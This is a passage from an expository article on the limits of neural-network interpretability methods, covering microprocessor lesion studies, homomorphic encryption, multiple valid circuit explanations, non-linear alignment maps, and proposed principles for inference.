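They lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped just one, and the rest had no effect. A neuroscientist might call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a Donkey Kong transistor, and it would form a double dissociation with one that only Space Invaders needs. But the games are programs in memory, and the chip runs all of them with the same general-purpose parts. A transistor in an adder can be essential to just one game simply because of how that game uses addition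 while starting up.

The other methods also found patterns that resembled results from brains:

- Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and found a few transistors whose spike rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. The relationship probably reflects differences between stages of the game.
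- Averaging activity over areas of the chip, much as a scan does, produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- A test of whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
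- When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some components closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory.

The last result is correct, and the chip depends on both signals. But knowing that a processor has a clock doesn't explain how it adds two numbers. Access to the complete data did not prevent false conclusions, and several true ones were too shallow to be useful.

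A chip differs from a brain in several ways. A small team designed it, it has little redundancy, and a typical neuron has thousands of times more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences and advise caution in generalising from chips to brains. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has only one type of transistor and no noise.

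A more serious objection is to the experiments, and Jonas and Kording raise much of it themselves. They simulated only the start of each game, and starting any game uses much of the chip. Lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as addition. Neuroscientists try to choose tasks that differ in only one respect, so the study is mainly evidence against what Jonas and Kording call the "naïve use" of these methods. Forcing a transistor on also isn't the same as removing it. Forcing it off might have given different counts, just as the choice of replacement value affects the results of ablation in a network.

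Lindsay considers artificial neural networks a better test than a microprocessor because they share more with brains, including weighted sums and processing spread over many units. Lindsay also sees an advantage in nobody knowing beforehand how a trained network works, since people who know the right answer may steer an analysis toward it without noticing. But this also makes mistakes harder to recognise. Jonas and Kording could recognise a Donkey Kong transistor as a mistake only because they already knew what the chip's parts do.

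Interpretability researchers can run the controlled experiments that the processor study lacked. For example, they can write two sentences that differ only in which person gave a drink to the other, and compare the activations. But they still need some idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

### Computing on encrypted data

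Every state of the chip has a meaning that an engineer can look up. Lampinen and colleagues describe a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted state that, if decrypted, would give the result of the same step in the ordinary calculation.

For example, a digit can be encrypted by adding a random secret digit, the key, and keeping only the last digit of the result. With keys of 8 and 5, the numbers 3 and 4 become 1 and 9. Adding 1 and 9 and keeping the last digit gives 0. Someone who knows the keys can subtract 8 and 5 from this in the same way to get 7, the correct sum. Someone who sees only 1, 9 and 0 learns nothing about the original numbers, because any two digits could produce 1 and 9 with the right keys. If the keys changed every time, a decoder trained on thousands of these states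 would do no better than chance. Fully homomorphic schemes can carry out any calculation built from addition and multiplication.

A system can therefore use information that an observer with access to every state cannot practically decode. A researcher could still show that an encrypted state matters without knowing what it contains, because replacing the whole state with another made with the same keys would change the final answer.

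Trained networks are unlikely to compute on encrypted states. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and networks toward simpler formats. A language model also receives and produces ordinary text, so it would have to encrypt and decrypt its own states, and its weights would contain whatever was needed for decryption. The example shows that reading every state doesn't guarantee understanding, but it isn't evidence that real networks are this opaque.

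Lampinen and colleagues also describe a more ordinary way interventions can fall short. Researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with other methods, such as regression or clustering. These methods favour features that account for much of the variance, so researchers may never test those that account for less. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of the rest, making that feature look like the only cause. Successful interventions therefore show that the known features matter, but don't rule out that others matter too.

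### Too many fits and too many causes

Even complete data may fit more than one explanation, in which case the question is not identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two ways this happens.

Underspecification occurs when many explanations predict the recorded data equally well. Suppose a researcher has 500 labelled sentences and records the activations of 4,000 units for each. Unless some of the activation vectors happen to be linearly dependent, infinitely many linear probes will classify all 500 sentences correctly, and these probes can disagree about the next sentence. The usual remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example by limiting the power of the probe.

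A behaviour is overdetermined when several parts of the network are each enough to produce it. The paper's appendix gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check that the output stays the same. A alone passes this test, since the output still equals X when B is zero. B alone also passes, and so does the pair. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no preference for simplicity can break it, because the two units are interchangeable.

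A different kind of intervention separates the candidates. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network's output becomes 1. If B alone were the circuit, A would be irrelevant and the output would be 0. The table shows the output that each explanation predicts.

| | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
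| B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both units is right every time. The appendix also shows that if some explanation fits perfectly, adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that do. Full access helps here because researchers can run far more of these tests on a network than on a brain. But in this example they know which units to change. In a large network, a redundant pathway may matter only for certain inputs, and researchers often don't know which interventions would expose it.

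### Thousands of perfect explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many explanations can fit a trained network, using networks small enough to check nearly all the possibilities. One had two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They first looked for circuits by running every subnetwork that connected the inputs to the output on its own, and 85 of these computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

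They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looking for units that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching:

1. Choose an intermediate result in the algorithm, give it the value it would have for another input, and work out the algorithm's new answer.
2. Make the corresponding change in the network, by replacing the activations of the matching units with those from the other input.
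3. Check whether the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The share of cases in which the two agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to units that reached 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

The total of 45,543 probably overstates the disagreement, because some circuits may differ only by a connection that has little effect. The circuit search also tested only whether each part could do the task alone, a test that failed to separate A from B. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they survived interventions and include different accounts of how the network computes its answer.

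When the networks' layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. If anything, these counts are too low, because the search left out circuits that used most of the network.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so it places few constraints on an explanation. A richer task might leave fewer possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that.

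In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers, which were very small, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that the problem can also occur in larger networks, but not how common it is in language models. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should explain why. This is reasonable because current methods use much the same tests.

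### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions come from causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Roughly, a network does so if changing the algorithm's intermediate results has the same effects as making the corresponding changes in the network. This standard is far stricter than decoding, but it still requires a rule for which changes correspond. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the result depends heavily on that rule.

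One of their tests uses incomplete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm computes one intermediate value, which is whether the giver was named first or second. Here the giver was named second, so the answer is the person named first. Replacing this value with the one from a sentence whose giver was named first changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi".

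A language model need not store this value in any single unit. Researchers therefore train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that gives a layer's activations new coordinates. They set some of the coordinates aside for the intermediate result, swap them and convert back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with those coordinates taken from φ(h_other))

Here h is the activation vector for the sentence and h_other is the vector for the other sentence. Usually φ is linear and rotates the activation space, but the theory of causal abstraction does not require this.

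Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and must be able to lead to every output. The network must have enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

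The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table that implements the algorithm, whether or not the network does. If every input produces a different activation vector, the vector identifies the input and therefore everything the algorithm would calculate from it. For each possible swap, the map can then supply an activation vector that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer.

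The proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sufficiently complex map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on examples not used to train it, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of the model's training.

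Linear maps gave a more sensible result. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. This supports restricting φ to linear maps, as does the fact that transformers pass information along through linear operations. But networks can store information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes.

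The choice of map can also affect conclusions about where a network holds intermediate results. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which would suggest that the intermediate results were no longer there. With nonlinear maps, the difference between the layers disappeared.

A comparison with random networks gives partial protection, since it rules out the eight-layer map but not the linear map. It can't show that the linear map has found the only algorithm that fits, because Méloux's two algorithms for XOR both passed the same kind of intervention test.

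### The cost of searching for circuits

Méloux and colleagues could try almost every circuit only because their networks were tiny. The XOR network has 18 connections, which gives 262,144 possible subsets. With five units per layer instead of three, it would have 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which alone give about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets.

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. A hundred names can be arranged in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly. The question is whether a similar shortcut exists for finding circuits. Méloux and colleagues conclude that interpretability questions are intrinsically hard, citing two 2024 papers by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham on the computational complexity of such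 searches. However, worst-case results of this kind only rule out an efficient method that works on every possible network. One might still work well on the networks that training tends to produce.

In practice, researchers use approximations, most of which score parts individually. Testing every head in GPT-2 small separately takes 144 ablations, and testing every pair takes another 10,296. Gong and colleagues studied eleven heads, three name movers and eight backups, and there are more than nine quadrillion sets of that size. They avoided searching them all by starting with a specific hypothesis, that a backup matters more once the name movers are removed. A good hypothesis can therefore replace a search too large to complete, but researchers who score heads one at a time may never see a reason to form one like this.

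### Levels of analysis

Some researchers respond to these problems by asking for more kinds of evidence. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A pocket calculator, for example, might add numbers by working from right to left and carrying digits, using transistors to perform each step. Jonas and Kording measured every transistor in a microprocessor but could not work out the procedure from those measurements.

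Vilas and colleagues apply lessons from cognitive neuroscience to interpretability. They recommend explaining a model at several connected levels and designing experiments to disprove those explanations. An account of how a model recalls facts would then need to specify both the steps and the layers involved, and a result at one level could rule out a proposal at another.

This approach doesn't rely on any single test, because none is enough. An explanation that survives is more trustworthy, but others may also survive. Moving to a higher level helps when explanations differ only in where a procedure takes place, since they can still describe the same procedure, but not when two different procedures fit the same network, as they did for XOR.

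### Five principles for inference

Hu and colleagues propose five principles, each of which separates a finding from a stronger claim that researchers might be tempted to make:

| Finding | What still needs to be shown |
|---|---|
| A neuron, feature or circuit shows a clear pattern | That this is the right kind of part to explain the behaviour |
| Information is present | That the system uses it |
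| Changing a part affects the output | What operation the part performs |
| Several parts have known roles | How the parts depend on each other |
| An explanation works in one case | Which aspects stay the same in other cases |

They add that every result depends on how researchers measured it. A study may address only some of these questions, and answering one can lead researchers to revisit an earlier one.

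The evidence in the last row partly addresses the problem of multiple explanations. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent over training, and across tasks and model sizes, even when its individual components changed. They also cite a 2026 study in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features but covered much the same subspaces. These results would support claims about an algorithm or subspace better than claims about a particular head or feature.

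However, consistency across networks does not prove that an explanation is correct. Different networks may resemble each other because they learned from similar data, and the same faulty method could produce the same mistake in all of them. The principles also provide no standard for when evidence is sufficient and no way to choose between two explanations that have passed every test so far. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct account of a model only provides hypotheses about the world outside it, which researchers have to test separately.

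### Explanations that only need to work

Another response, the pragmatic view, is to stop looking for the one true explanation and to count an explanation as good if it lets people predict and control the system. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but give the same predictions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued similarly in the dispute over patching illusions, saying in part that explanations found by their method still let people predict and control the model.

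*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this view in statistical terms. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, and asks researchers to state three choices in advance: which questions the stand-in should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. For example, a circuit might only have to predict the output when the rest of the network is set to zero, or it might also have to predict the effect of setting each unit to a new value. Once researchers fix these choices, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact, though other choices could favour a different explanation. If several explanations do equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

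On this view, researchers no longer claim to have found what the network really does. But the paper argues that people who want the true algorithm have the same problem, because they too need evidence that singles it out. It adds that useful methods still need proper controls, since a method can look useful in a test that a random network would also pass.

The bigger problem is that prediction and control are only as good as the range of tests. If a researcher never changes A or B directly, "A alone" and "B alone" both accurately predict the small network's output. Their predictions differ once something activates A while the input is 0. Similarly, two explanations of why a language model answers honestly could agree in every test but differ in a situation that no one has tried. Reporting both would at least show where their predictions differ and which experiment to run next.
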